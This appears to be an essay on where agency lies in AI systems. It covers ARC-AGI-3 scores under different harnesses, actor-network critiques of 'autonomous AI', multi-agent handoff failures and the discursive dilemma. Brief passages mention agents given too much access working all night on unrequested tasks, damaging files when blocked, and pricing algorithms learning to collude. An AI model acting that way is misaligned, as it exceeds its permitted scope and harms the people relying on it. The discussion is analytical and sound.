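| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points | Cost of the Standard run (thousand US dollars) | Cost of the adapter run (thousand US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
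| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | 26 | 17 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | 37 | 18 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | 41 | 19 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | 48 | 19 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | 38 | 21 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | 50 | 23 |

At the same "high" setting, switching from the Standard harness to the adapter raises the score by 45 points. Raising the effort from low to max also adds 45 points in the Standard harness, but less than one in the adapter. The adapter's scores are so close to the maximum that they may hide real differences between the settings. Still, Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter scored 34 points higher than Astra with maximum effort in the Standard harness, and the scoring ceiling can't explain that gap.

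This makes it hard to divide the score between the model and its scaffold. How much more reasoning helps depends on whether the harness keeps it, and how much keeping it helps depends on what the model has worked out. The Standard harness is also a scaffold, because the model could not make a move without one, so scores under it don't measure the model alone.

The 99.9% is arguably Astra's real ability. The adapter contains no hints about the games and preserves only Astra's own reasoning. It is also arguably closer to human conditions, because the people in ARC Prize's tests kept their memories between moves. But ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should manage with the minimal harness, and only a shared harness allows a like-for-like comparison between companies. ARC Prize now reports both numbers because they answer different questions. Each score describes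 a model in a particular harness at a particular setting. A difference between two models' scores can be attributed to the models alone only if everything else stays the same.

Press coverage dropped this condition almost at once. As TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, the comparison that spread set Astra's 99.9%, achieved with the adapter, against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, achieved with the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison without a caveat. Under the Standard harness the gap was 55 points, still a large advance but smaller than the 92 points that readers saw.

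An earlier dispute over Sol may contain another such mix-up. In July OpenAI ran Sol through its own interface with two settings, one that retains reasoning and one that compacts old context, and Sol scored 38.3%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares this with Sol's official 7.8%, which would be almost a fivefold rise. But OpenAI's own post is titled *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The two comparisons probably differ because their baselines come from different sets of games. Sol had scored 13.33% on the public games, and 38.3% is close to three times that, while the 7.8% comes from a set that ARC Prize keeps semi-private.

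François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, replied to OpenAI that general settings available to every customer are fair, but harnesses built for the benchmark are not. An earlier experiment with Duke University supports the distinction. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with a hand-crafted harness on a game its builders knew, but 0% with the same harness on an unfamiliar game. Much of the credit for the 97.1% should go to the people who understood the game and wrote the harness.

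Some scores don't belong to any one model. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 98.98% for a harness in which Claude Opus 4.8 plays every game first, an earlier Claude Fable replays any game where Opus scored below 80, and the higher score counts. Strands Agents, which offers an open-source kit for building agents, claims 99.95% for a harness around Opus 5, a model that scored about 30% in ARC Prize's own test. Strands Agents presents the gap as intelligence that goes unused without a harness. ARC Prize has not verified the 98.98%, and Strands Agents also ran its own test, so both figures are less reliable than the Astra results.

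Sometimes the model builds part of the scaffold during the game. In a third harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run its own code. For a maze game, it wrote a program to find routes, added others for combat and moving patrols, and used another to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize says these results show "the combined performance of the model and its tools". That is right, but here the model made the tools, so the usual distinction between a model and the engineers' scaffold doesn't quite apply.

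The data suppliers may also deserve some of the credit. ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's score of 30% to stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests another factor, though it notes that Anthropic has not explained the gain. Opus 5 was the first of its line to come after the test's format became public, so its training data could have included similar puzzles in which annotators had labelled good moves, failed attempts and recoveries. On a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on that genre of game, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

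The gap between harnesses has persisted since the first Astra. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a report for a small Pakistani technology site on results from December, lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% with an adapter and 70.3% under the Standard harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best Standard score, 81.2%. If these figures are right, the models still differ clearly under the Standard harness, while Astra and Argon score almost the same with adapters. The report is a secondary source, and each company's adapter is different, so the sizes of the two gaps are weak evidence of which company has the better scaffold.

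### What ties the parts together

The control loop is the tie most like the ones Latour describes. Before such loops were common, a person using a chatbot to write software copied its code out of the chat window, ran it and pasted the error message back in. The loop replaces the person in these steps, as the cam did on Newcomen's engine. Each output produces the next input, and the sequence can go on for hours.

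Stored notes carry information from early steps to later ones. Under the Standard harness, Astra wrote notes in its own shorthand. One entry recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates, the direction the player faced, and that the player was carrying nothing. Other notes listed planned moves in order. Without such notes, each request would have started almost from scratch.

When several agents work together, they need more ties to hold them together. Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, compares groups of agents with human organizations and finds that they face similar problems, such as dividing the work and catching errors before they spread. People in a firm stay in their roles because of employment, trust, professional identity and a sense of responsibility. Liu argues that agents stay in theirs because of prompts, memory, shared formats, tools, permissions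 and automatic checks. For example, an agent reviews a contract because its prompt assigns it that role and a rule requires a review before the next step.

For that reason, nobody has to win an agent over the way Callon's researchers had to win over the fishermen. An engineer who wants a reviewer can start one with a paragraph of instructions. People still have to write the instructions, set the permissions and repair the tools. Anthropic also adjusts its safeguards between releases. In early testing, its classifiers blocked about 55% fewer requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and customers will probably see this as Fable becoming more helpful.

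Shared weights tie the instances of a model together in a way that has no real equivalent in Latour's cases. The allies that Diesel had to hold together were all different, and some could leave. A thousand instances of one model have the same weights, so they tend to have the same skills, habits and blind spots. A company can change all of them at once by replacing the weights, whereas it would have to retrain a thousand employees one by one. Because the character is the same everywhere, people who have used different instances can compare their experiences and believe they have met the same AI.

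Things can be alike without acting together. Two Kodak cameras from the same factory are nearly identical, but nothing one does affects the other. The parts of a windmill act together even though they are very different. Copies of a model in separate conversations are more like the cameras. If a buyer and a seller each had an instance negotiate for them, the two instances would work against each other despite having identical weights. For a thousand copies to act together like the parts of a windmill, someone has to connect them through messages, shared files or a common task, or the copies have to find a way to do it themselves.

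Shared weights can also weaken a group whose members are supposed to check one another. In the cotton mill, the machine caught the worker's lapses partly because it was not prone to them itself. A reviewer with the same weights as the author may overlook the same mistake. Liu calls the result pseudo-diversity, and argues that adding agents does not add independent judgment when their errors are correlated. He expects free-form debate among agents to scale poorly unless they draw on different models, tools or evidence.

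### What pulls them apart

Lost context causes much of the harm. The official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to keep reconstructing its understanding of the game. Astra's results suggest how much extra work this creates. On the cases it solved under both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, and were about 3.7 times faster.

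In a group, context can disappear every time work passes from one agent to another. Liu calls the cost of keeping it usable "contextual transaction cost", and writes the cost of a single event *e*, such as one handoff, as a weighted sum:

$$\text{cost}(e) = w_1 T + w_2 H + w_3 L + w_4 D + w_5 V + w_6 G$$

Here *T* is the burden of extra text and delay, *H* the handoff itself, *L* what gets lost in summarizing, *D* the drift in meaning, *V* the work of checking and *G* the burden of oversight. Each *w* is the weight of an item. Adding up all the events in a run gives the total burden of organizing the work that way. Liu's rule is that a group does better than a simpler arrangement only if its gains from specialization, parallel work, diversity and checking exceed the sum of this burden, the extra computing and any added risk.

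Suppose one agent reads a long contract and reports to a second that a clause is "probably enforceable, but one case goes the other way". If the second agent shortens this to "enforceable" in its summary, a third has no reason to look for the case. Liu lists this among the characteristic failures of agent groups, which often treat a compressed summary as authoritative. Another is manufactured consensus, where several agents agree without independent grounds.

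To test the idea, Liu simulated 8,000 tasks under seven forms of organization and also recorded real agents repairing software, answering questions about long documents, reviewing legal texts and summarizing research. Groups that copied human arrangements, such as committees, often did worse when they added handoffs and checking, while groups with a shared record of the work did better. A simulation can show that the mechanism can produce this pattern, but its outcome depends partly on the costs he built into it. He does not present his results as an estimate of how often agent groups fail in ordinary use.

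Changing the scaffold can stop an agent from working even when the model stays the same, as with the 97.1% and 0% results for Opus 4.6. Milder versions of the problem occur in everyday products. Expert teams using Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific tasks reported significant operational trouble. Anthropic's safety report, as quoted by thezvi, attributed the trouble more to particular product surfaces and tool use than to the model's ability. The scientists presumably saw it as a failure of the AI.

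Agents can also conflict because people have given them different jobs. For example, a solver may be prompted to finish quickly and a reviewer to find faults. Their disagreements are useful if a rule or person settles them. Otherwise, the two may keep revising the same paragraph, or the reviewer may approve whatever the solver sends. Fable has such a conflict by design, since its classifiers may block a question that its model is ready to answer. The customer then sees a single polite reply written by a different model.

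Liu recommends that designers decide in advance what evidence must accompany an agent's output, which records to keep and where a person must decide. This matters when a group of agents gives a lawyer a finished contract review that is wrong. She sees one mistaken document and blames the AI, but an engineer who reads the log may find the handoff where a summary dropped the contrary case.

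## The argument that autonomous AI is an artifact of description

The lawyer who blames "the AI" for a faulty contract review is using a phrase that many scholars of technology distrust. They object that it makes a large collection of people, data and machines look like one thing, which then gets the credit and the blame. This objection can easily lead to the stronger conclusion that autonomous AI exists only in the way people describe it, but the critics mostly do not draw that conclusion.

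### AI as a "thing"

In *The uncontroversial 'thingness' of AI*, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman (2023) asks how people came to treat AI as a thing without controversy, when they argue about almost everything "it" does. People who say AI will cure cancer and people who say it will put millions out of work both assume there is an "it" to argue about. Suchman borrows the philosopher Helen Verran's phrase "hardening of the categories" for the way such a grouping becomes solid, which makes it easier to invest in whatever is called AI. In her view, warnings can also harden the category, because each new controversy reinforces the assumption that AI exists and acts. She concludes that critics who don't question the category may end up strengthening it.

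Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, quotes two of her claims. One is that "AI" is a label for the currently dominant techniques that extract statistical correlations from large datasets. The other is that the term's "strategic vagueness" serves its promoters, because journalists, policy makers and the public assume that somebody else knows what it refers to.

The name "AI" covers programs that predict the shapes of proteins, recommend films, play chess and write letters. A minister who has read about the protein programs may be more willing to buy one that scores benefit claims, although the two have little in common except the name. Suchman's account of who gains from this vagueness is plausible. The word "strategic" suggests that somebody planned it, which is harder to establish, since a word can become vague through careless use and still make money for people who sell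 products under it.

LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, find a similar vagueness in the field's technical vocabulary. Words such as "hallucination", "alignment" and "agent" have a narrow technical definition and a broader human meaning, and people who use them can draw on both. To an engineer, an agent may be just a model that calls tools in a loop. In ordinary English, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person, or for reasons of their own. A company can suggest the ordinary meaning in its advertising, then claim it meant the technical one when somebody objects.

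*Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) examines the politics of public statements by influential technology commentators and finds four recurring themes. The commentators equate human and artificial intelligence and suggest that AI affects everyone equally. They credit AI with agency while hiding the part that people play in developing it. Their economic assumptions support particular political interests, and their assumptions about time leave less room for democratic intervention. A sentence such as "AI will transform your job by 2030" combines most of these themes. It makes the change sound inevitable and leaves out the managers who will decide whether to buy the software.

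Grammar has the same effect. Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI* objects to phrasings like "ChatGPT helps the students", which make the system the actor and obscure the people who build and use it. If a reporter writes instead that a university bought licences and its students use ChatGPT to draft essays, readers know whom to ask about the results.

### Machines and their human assistants

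In *Bruno Latour and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Tommaso Venturini makes a claim about the systems themselves. He worked with Latour, who died in 2022, and tries to work out what Latour would have said about programs that generate text and images. Latour wrote almost nothing on the subject apart from a dialogue with the novelist Richard Powers, published in 1998.

In the dialogue they discuss the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell them apart. Latour proposes a Turing test for shovelling. Anyone could tell a labourer from an earth-moving machine, because the machine shifts tons, and people built it to do so. He asks why anyone would conclude from this difference that machines are escaping human control. He also thinks the usual test is unrealistic, because it sets an isolated person against an isolated machine,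 and neither exists. The person has had years of schooling, and the machine has its programmers.

Venturini applies this to current systems and concludes that they exist only through their human assistants. In "unsupervised" learning, nobody tags the examples, but people still have to write, collect and clean the texts. Much of the labelling that other systems need has gone to poorly paid workers in the Global South. When early models trained on the web repeated its racism, developers brought in people to judge the answers. Venturini argues from the history of technology that "nothing ever breaks free from anything", and he dismisses the singularity, the hypothetical moment when AI escapes from its makers.

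One of Venturini's supporting points, made in 2023, is now dated. He argued that two chatbots could not improve by talking to each other, because no rule settles which of two texts is better as the rules of chess settle who won. Companies now use models to score other models' answers during training. Venturini could reply that people wrote the criteria and chose the scoring models, so the human work has moved rather than disappeared, as he says of unsupervised learning. But if that work keeps moving further from the moment of action, the distance matters, and a list of everyone who contributed doesn't record it.

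### Where the choices happen

The sociologist Francis Lee, who has studied life science laboratories on and off since 2011, examines how scientists decide what to leave to machines in *Reassembling Agency* (2025). He calls this "agencing", a verb made from "agency". It includes both arranging people and instruments so that some of them have room to choose and arguing about whether the arrangement is a good one.

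Lee describes three styles, which real laboratories mix. In a concentrated style, researchers study a few specimens in great detail, for example by photographing an animal's regrowing limb every day, and worry about not knowing their material well enough. In a panoramic style, there are too many samples for anyone to know individually, so researchers use algorithms to clean and compare them, and worry about noise. In an emergent style, researchers train a machine-learning model to make predictions, and focus on preparing its data and choosing how to measure its success.

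The emergent style is closest to what people now call AI. In a scene that Lee put together from several interviews, a computer scientist says, admitting that he is exaggerating a little, that 85% of machine-learning work is data work. He marvels that a model for detecting depression in mothers' faces also grouped the images by actor, which he had not told it to do. A model can find a pattern that nobody chose even when people made nearly all the choices that led to it.

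Lee also points out that when a laboratory imports a trained model, it imports choices other people made elsewhere. Some positions in a network leave more room for choice than others. He cites research on a grocery store whose layout and price displays put shoppers at a disadvantage when they try to calculate what to buy.

Lee treats who or what shapes the direction of a collective as an empirical question. He finds that AI has changed laboratories less than the hype suggests, because statisticians have long depended on data that other people collected. But the answer could differ in other cases. Someone who followed a coding agent through a night's work might find a person approving every step, or hundreds of steps that nobody saw until morning.

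### From talk to machines

These critics make different kinds of claims. Suchman, and Garibay-Petersen and colleagues, discuss how people talk about AI and who gains from it, so their evidence comes from public talk. Venturini writes about what AI systems need to exist, and his evidence is datasets, workers and engineers. Showing that no AI system acts on its own would require evidence of what a system does when nobody is choosing its steps.

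A study of how newspapers write about sharks might find that reporters turn hundreds of species into one monster, that film studios profit from the monster, and that it distracts readers from the fishing fleets that are emptying the sea. Sharks would still hunt even if all these findings were true.

Suchman says she does not mean to deny the techniques that "travel under the sign of AI". She asks for closer attention to where they are and what effects they have.

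Venturini's claim about machines concerns only one of two meanings of "autonomous." A system may be autonomous because it needs no support, or because it chooses its steps without anyone's approval. A diver on an air hose, for example, depends on the boat's crew at every moment but still decides where to swim. Venturini has good evidence that no AI system is autonomous in the first sense, but people who worry about autonomous AI are usually worried about the second.

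### An argument in four steps

Concluding from these claims that autonomous AI is an illusion requires a further argument. Actor-network theory seems to supply one, though none of the critics sets it out in this form.

1. "The AI" names a network of people and things.
2. The unity of that network results from simplification.
3. Something whose unity results from simplification is not a real agent.
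4. Therefore, autonomous AI is an artifact of description.

The claim that "the AI" names a network is the safest of these. Mollick's six games needed weights, a scaffold, two control apps and Mollick himself. But actor-network theorists say the same of every actor, from a door closer to a government, so being a network can't set AI apart from things people already accept as agents. Belonging to the network also doesn't settle who did what within it. Someone who answered a forum question about USB devices years ago may have contributed to the games, but that person did not decide which of the keyboard's two apps to examine first.

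Whether the network's unity results from simplification depends on what "the AI" means. If it means the whole industry, as it does in Suchman's writing, the unity does largely result from simplification. Protein predictors, chatbots and rival companies share a name, but nothing makes them act together.

A scaffolded agent is different because the model and its scaffold can affect each other, whatever anyone calls the combination. GPT-6 Astra scored far higher on ARC Prize's games when its harness preserved its reasoning, and it would be hard to explain that gap by how people describe the system.

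"Simplification" also covers two processes. An observer simplifies a network by ignoring its parts, which leaves the network unchanged. An engineer simplifies the parts themselves, for example by giving every appliance the same plug, so that they fit together better. In Law's account, the parts first act as one and then drop out of sight, so treating their unity as a result of their disappearance reverses the order.

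### Persons, banks and armies

If nothing that owes its unity to simplification is a real agent, then friends, banks and armies are no more agents than AI is. People see a friend, not a collection of organs, habits and equipment. Small businesses saw the bank BCCI simply as a safe place for their money. Townspeople who watch an army approach see only "the enemy", not its cooks or its quarrels.

A philosopher could accept that, and some do doubt that a person is more than a series of connected parts and events. But then "autonomous AI is an artifact" would mean only that AI is as unreal as the people who own it, which would give nobody a reason to worry about it less. BCCI was a network too, and that did not reduce its depositors' losses.

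Neither Law nor Latour makes the claim. Law writes that an actor is also a network, but he doesn't conclude that he himself is not an actor. Latour writes that airlines fly, crediting the action to the association that carries it out. In their theory, connections give an actor its powers. Venturini follows them when he says that a large and varied network of allies lets today's systems do what their "less plugged-in predecessors" could not. Someone who holds this view can't also hold that a thing is unable to act because it is a network.

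A narrower version of the argument is more believable. It holds that something whose unity results *only* from simplification is not an agent. The stars of the constellation Orion, for example, lie at very different distances and do nothing together as a hunter. People see a hunter only because they view the stars from Earth and connect them into a figure.

If that version replaces the third step, however, the second step must be that AI systems, too, are unified only in how observers see them. Establishing that requires evidence about how the parts behave, and evidence about how people describe them is not enough. The original argument seemed not to need evidence about behavior because it used "unity" in two senses. In the claim that unity results from simplification, the word meant looking like one thing, but the conclusion that such a thing is not an agent requires it to mean acting as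 one.

### What the critics can answer

A defender of the critics can fairly say that this was never their argument, because they relocate agency rather than deny it. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues complain that talk of AI's agency hides the role of human beings. Venturini calls a speed bump a social actor because it slows traffic as a policeman would, so he could hardly deny that a program that writes software is one too.

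On this reading, the critics' central point is about responsibility and doesn't depend on whether AI systems have goals. When a dog bites a visitor, the owner may have to pay, even though the dog did the biting. A full account has to mention both, because the owner is responsible and the next visitor needs to know that the dog bites. In the same way, a company can be fully responsible for something its agent did, even if the company never intended it. Critics can insist on the company's role without claiming that the agent did nothing.

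Proponents of the argument can also drop the general claim about networks and say that people differ from machines in some other way. Venturini observes that human beings are not self-sufficient either, since a city has to bring in food, water and heat and carry away waste before anyone in it can think. This weakens the case for using dependence to distinguish machines from people. But a person deprived of food feels their own hunger and looks for more, while a program whose server shuts down may have nothing at stake. A person also has one body and one life, whereas a model may run as a thousand instances that end without anyone noticing.

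These differences may be important, especially for deciding what we owe to people and to machines. But actor-network theory cannot supply them, because it has no account of what an intention is. A critic who relies on them is using a theory of mind and has to defend it against people who hold a different one. Many philosophers tie agency to inner states such as beliefs and desires and conclude that AI has none, while others judge agency by what a system observably does.

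A system could also lack beliefs and desires in the human sense and still cause harm. A program that feels nothing about its task may try another route when one is blocked, and may damage someone's files in the process. So even a good argument that machines lack these inner states would answer only part of the original worry.

### The same theory, used to find agents

In *A Criminology of Machines*, the criminologist Gian Maria Campedelli (2025) starts from actor-network theory but reaches almost the opposite recommendation. Criminologists have mostly seen AI as a tool for predicting or committing crimes, and he argues that they should recognize AI agents as entities with agency.

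He borrows generalized symmetry, translation and mediation from the theory. Mediation means that things alter human intentions as they carry them out. He argues that when AI agents pass their outputs to one another with no person in between, a crime can emerge from the whole network without anyone intending it.

In one of Campedelli's examples, which predates the current generation of AI, pricing algorithms in Germany's petrol market and in online retail learned to sustain collusive pricing without explicit instructions to do so. He sees a "liability gap" because it is hard to say who committed the offence. A critic who follows Suchman would point to the owners who chose the software and kept the profits. Both descriptions fit the case. We can't infer from the owners' profits whether the algorithms responded to one another's prices, or from those responses what the owners knew.

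Campedelli's argument depends less on actor-network theory than it first appears to. The theory also counts a speed bump as an actant, so it gives criminologists no reason to single out AI agents. He takes that reason from philosophers who treat agency as a matter of degree and look for interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. Unlike a speed bump, a pricing algorithm adapts, for example when a competitor changes its price. He adds that the social side of agency, the ability to affect relationships, does not imply consciousness or intent.

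He also departs from the theory when he sets firms and states aside on the grounds that they are, roughly speaking, collectives of humans. Law would have counted a firm's computers and filing cabinets as members too.

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, also want governments to stop treating some AI systems as tools. They call AI a fourth societal actor, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They mention actor-network theory only as further reading and deliberately take a different approach. In their view, something functions as an actor when others have to organize their behaviour around its operations, have to treat its outputs as decisions that need a response, and cannot easily bypass it. One of their examples is a bank's fraud-detection system that freezes a customer's account.

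Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues use corporations and states as precedents. Courts let companies own property and sue because people were already negotiating with them and being constrained by them. Nobody had to decide whether a company has a soul. Markets also shape behaviour profoundly, but they fail the test because their outcomes are not the decisions of any organized entity. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe their claim as functional, meaning that it concerns the part AI plays in institutions and leaves open what AI is.

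Their test mostly measures how other people respond to a system, so it is a good test of attribution but cannot show whether the system is a coherent unit. The customer with the frozen account has to respond to something, but she will call the bank, which may be the only actor she has in mind. They also argue that AI systems, unlike markets, have identifiable boundaries, set by particular algorithms, training data and settings of use. A product like Fable, which passes some questions to older models without changing its name, suggests that these boundaries can be hard to find.

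*The Digital Gorilla* and Suchman both start from the fact that people already deal with AI as an actor. Suchman thinks this habit serves the people who sell AI and wants to unsettle it, whereas Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues want to build checks and balances around it. Her warning bears on their proposal, since giving AI an official place beside the state could strengthen the image of AI as an actor. But a regulator who refused to name AI systems at all would find it difficult to write a rule about them.

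### Who speaks for the scallops?

If actor-network theory can be used both to play down AI's agency and to play it up, it may let writers put agency wherever they like. The sociologists Collins and Yearley raised this suspicion in *Epistemological chicken* (1992), long before the current debate. The title refers to a game in which players run across a road in front of traffic and the last to go wins. Collins and Yearley thought sociologists of science had been playing a version of it, with each new school daring to doubt more than the one before.

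They objected in particular to Callon's account of the scallops. When Callon writes that the larvae refuse to anchor, he may be claiming to know what larvae do. That claim requires the marine biologists' methods, and since he is a sociologist, he has to take the biologists' word for it. This gives back to scientists the authority that sociologists had learned to question. If he is not claiming to know, then the refusal is only a phrase in his story, and the larvae have only the agency he chose to give them.

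Collins had a position of his own to defend. *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"* describes him as a "sociological foundationalist", because he explains scientists' decisions by social factors alone and treats the natural world as though it had no effect on what they perceive. For someone who works this way, giving a scallop a part in the explanation is a mistake of method. Callon would answer that this exempts society from the doubt Collins applies to nature.

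Callon and Latour replied in the same volume with *Don't Throw the Baby Out with the Bath School!* (Collins worked at the University of Bath). They denied that they were handing nature back to scientists or that they believed scallops have wishes. They said their opponents had assumed from the start a fixed line between people who act and things that don't. Callon and Latour wanted to study how that line gets drawn, since engineers, scientists and lawyers redraw it all the time.

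The reply is a good defence of a research programme. It explains why a sociologist might follow a company, a court and an angry customer as they argue over whether "the AI" or somebody else made a decision. But it does not answer the objection about knowledge, because someone who wants to know whether larvae anchor still has to put collectors in the sea and count the larvae that attach.

The same goes for AI. A sociologist who writes that an agent "refused" an instruction may be relying on the developer's logs, and should then say so, because the developer has an interest in what they seem to show. Or the word may be a figure of speech, in which case it is evidence only of the writer's style. Running an experiment, as the biologists did, avoids this dilemma. Outsiders with access to an AI system can change its instructions, block a route or take away a tool, and watch what it does next. This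 is quicker than experimenting on scallops, since the researchers in Brittany had to wait for another season.

### What dependence leaves open

Of the critics' claims about the machines themselves, the one with the best evidence is that they depend on a great deal of support. This has practical consequences. Venturini writes that if we fear a rogue machine, the best we can do is try to unplug it through mathematics or engineering, but if we oppose an industrial conglomerate, we can use economic incentives, laws and public pressure. He prefers to follow the network, which offers many places to intervene. For example, a court can order a company to change a product, and a data centre can stop running it.

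These interventions work only if the people who provide the support know what the system is doing and are willing to stop it. A fraudulent bank needs its landlord, who may never hear of the fraud. Similarly, an engineer who keeps a server running supports every agent on it without choosing what any of them does.

The two dangers can also occur together. A company in a hurry may give an agent too much access, and the agent may then work all night on something nobody asked for. The company's haste is a matter for managers and courts, but someone still has to find out what the agent was doing and whether it would do it again with a different prompt.

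Venturini recalls Latour's comment on the 1997 chess match in which IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Latour saw Kasparov, the world chess association and hundreds of years of chess on one side, and a memory full of games that people had played and the labour of hundreds of IBM programmers on the other. He refused to see the match as humanity against the machine. His description is accurate, and the match could not have happened without everything he listed.

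During play, Deep Blue answered whatever Kasparov did with moves that served the goal of winning, including in positions no programmer had prepared for. This is a limited kind of goal-directed behaviour, and it doesn't require the machine to want anything. An observer can detect it by changing the position and watching the reply. A list of everyone who had worked on the machine would not help the observer predict its next move.

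## How a composite can have goals that none of its parts has

Deep Blue played to win because its programmers built it to win. Latour thinks a network can also come to pursue a goal that none of its members had when they joined, and that this commonly happens when people and things combine. His example in *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans* is a citizen who picks up a gun.

### The citizen and the gun

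In the American dispute over gun control, one side says that guns kill people, and the National Rifle Association (NRA) replies that people kill people. Latour, who admits to caricaturing both sides, treats the slogans as rival theories of what a tool adds to an action. Supporters of gun control think a gun can turn an angry but harmless citizen into a criminal. The NRA thinks a gun only makes killing faster, because a good citizen stays good with a gun in his hand and a murderer would otherwise have used a knife.

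Latour restates the dispute as a question about goals. A man wants revenge but is not strong enough to take it, so he gets a gun and forms a composite with it. If the composite pursues the man's original goal, the NRA is right and the gun is only a tool. If it shifts to the goal built into the gun, the man has become the instrument. Latour thinks the most common outcome is a new goal that matches neither, as when someone who only meant to injure an enemy wants to kill him once he has a gun in his hand.

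The example of the man with the gun is weaker than the idea it illustrates. Most guns are made for killing, so the man's new goal is hard to tell apart from the gun's purpose. The gun also changed only what the man wanted, so the goal still belongs to one part of the composite.

Latour also leaves open whether the new goal persists. The wish to kill might pass in a second or vanish when a friend takes the gun away, or the man might find another gun. If he does, the goal has outlived the composite that produced it and is now his alone. For a goal to belong to the composite, it would have to survive changes in the parts, a condition Latour doesn't consider.

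Another of Latour's examples shows why changes matter. On a campus with a speed bump, a driver slows down to protect his car's suspension, when he should do it to protect the students. A chancellor watching from her window can't tell why he slows down, and Latour says she doesn't need to. But if a contractor removes the bump, only a driver who cares about the students will still go slowly.

### Three reviewers and one release

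Philosophers who study group agents, collectives such as courts and firms that form judgments of their own and act on them, have a more exact account of how a group's view can differ from its members' views. The account began with a puzzle about voting that applies equally to machines.

Suppose three AI agents review every change to a company's software. Their instructions are to release a change if and only if its tests are sound and it is authorized. For one change, they answer as follows.

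| | Are the tests sound? | Is the change authorized? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer B | No | Yes | No |
| Reviewer C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer has reasoned correctly from its own answers, but the majority votes are inconsistent, because a majority accepts each of the two conditions for a release and a different majority refuses the release.

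The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed this problem in courts with several judges, who may have to decide whether a contract existed, whether the defendant broke it and whether he is liable. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) call the general problem a discursive dilemma, because it can arise wherever a group settles connected questions together.

The group can restore consistency by voting only on the conditions and deriving the decision from the results. Under this premise-based rule, it accepts that the tests are sound and that the change is authorized, so it releases the code, even though two of its three members judged release to be wrong. The group could instead keep the refusal and alter one of its other answers, for example by recording the change as unauthorized. That is also consistent, but it overrules the two reviewers who found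 the change authorized.

A group can even intend something that every member opposes. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) describes three workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a guard against electrocution. They will do it only if the danger is serious, the guard effective and the loss bearable. Each worker doubts a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice, but each condition has a majority of two to one. If they vote on the conditions, the chairperson can correctly announce that the company intends to give up the rise, although none of them intends it.

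Overruling the members like this is sometimes the right choice. Suppose each reviewer answers each question correctly four times out of five, independently of the others. When a change deserves release, the premise-based rule releases it about 80% of the time, compared with about 70% for a straight vote on release. When the tests are sound but nobody authorized the change, the premise-based rule releases it about 9% of the time, compared with about 7% for the straight vote. The better rule for a company depends on how much harm a bad release would do.

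AI reviewers are unlikely to be fully independent, given the pseudo-diversity that Liu describes. Three copies of one model would seldom disagree, so they would seldom face the dilemma, but their agreement would be weaker evidence that they are right. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that people monitoring such a system may be unable to tell a shared failure from genuine agreement.

### Why a better voting rule won't help

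List and Pettit prove that no cleverer way of combining the answers can avoid the choice, as long as it meets some modest-looking conditions.

Let *P* stand for "the tests are sound" and *Q* for "the change is authorized". The group has to judge *P*, *Q*, their conjunction *P* ∧ *Q* and the denial of that conjunction, ¬(*P* ∧ *Q*). A set of judgments is complete if it contains either each proposition or its negation. It is consistent if it never contains both. It is deductively closed if it also contains whatever its members logically entail, among the propositions at issue. List and Pettit assume that each individual's judgments have all three properties, and they ask for a rule that turns any such collection into group judgments that have them too. The rule must satisfy three conditions:

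- Universal domain: the rule accepts every possible combination of rational individual judgments.
- Anonymity: the outcome stays the same if members swap their sets of judgments, so nobody's judgment has special weight.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on what members think of that proposition, and depends on it in the same way for every proposition.

Their theorem states that no rule satisfying universal domain, anonymity and systematicity always produces group judgments that are complete, consistent and deductively closed.

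The reviewers' answers are enough to prove it for a group of three. Anonymity and systematicity mean that whether the group accepts a proposition depends only on how many members support it. *P*, *Q* and ¬(*P* ∧ *Q*) each have two supporters, so the group must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it believes *P* and *Q* while denying that both are true. If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept *P* ∧ *Q*, because it has rejected ¬(*P* ∧ *Q*). But *P* ∧ *Q* entails *P*, which it has also rejected.

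The same argument covers groups of other sizes. For a larger odd group, we can add members in pairs, one who accepts both *P* and *Q* and one who accepts neither, so that *P*, *Q* and *P* ∧ *Q* each gain one supporter. In an even-sized group, half the members can accept *P* ∧ *Q* while the other half deny it, and a rule that only counts supporters has to treat *P* ∧ *Q* and its negation alike.

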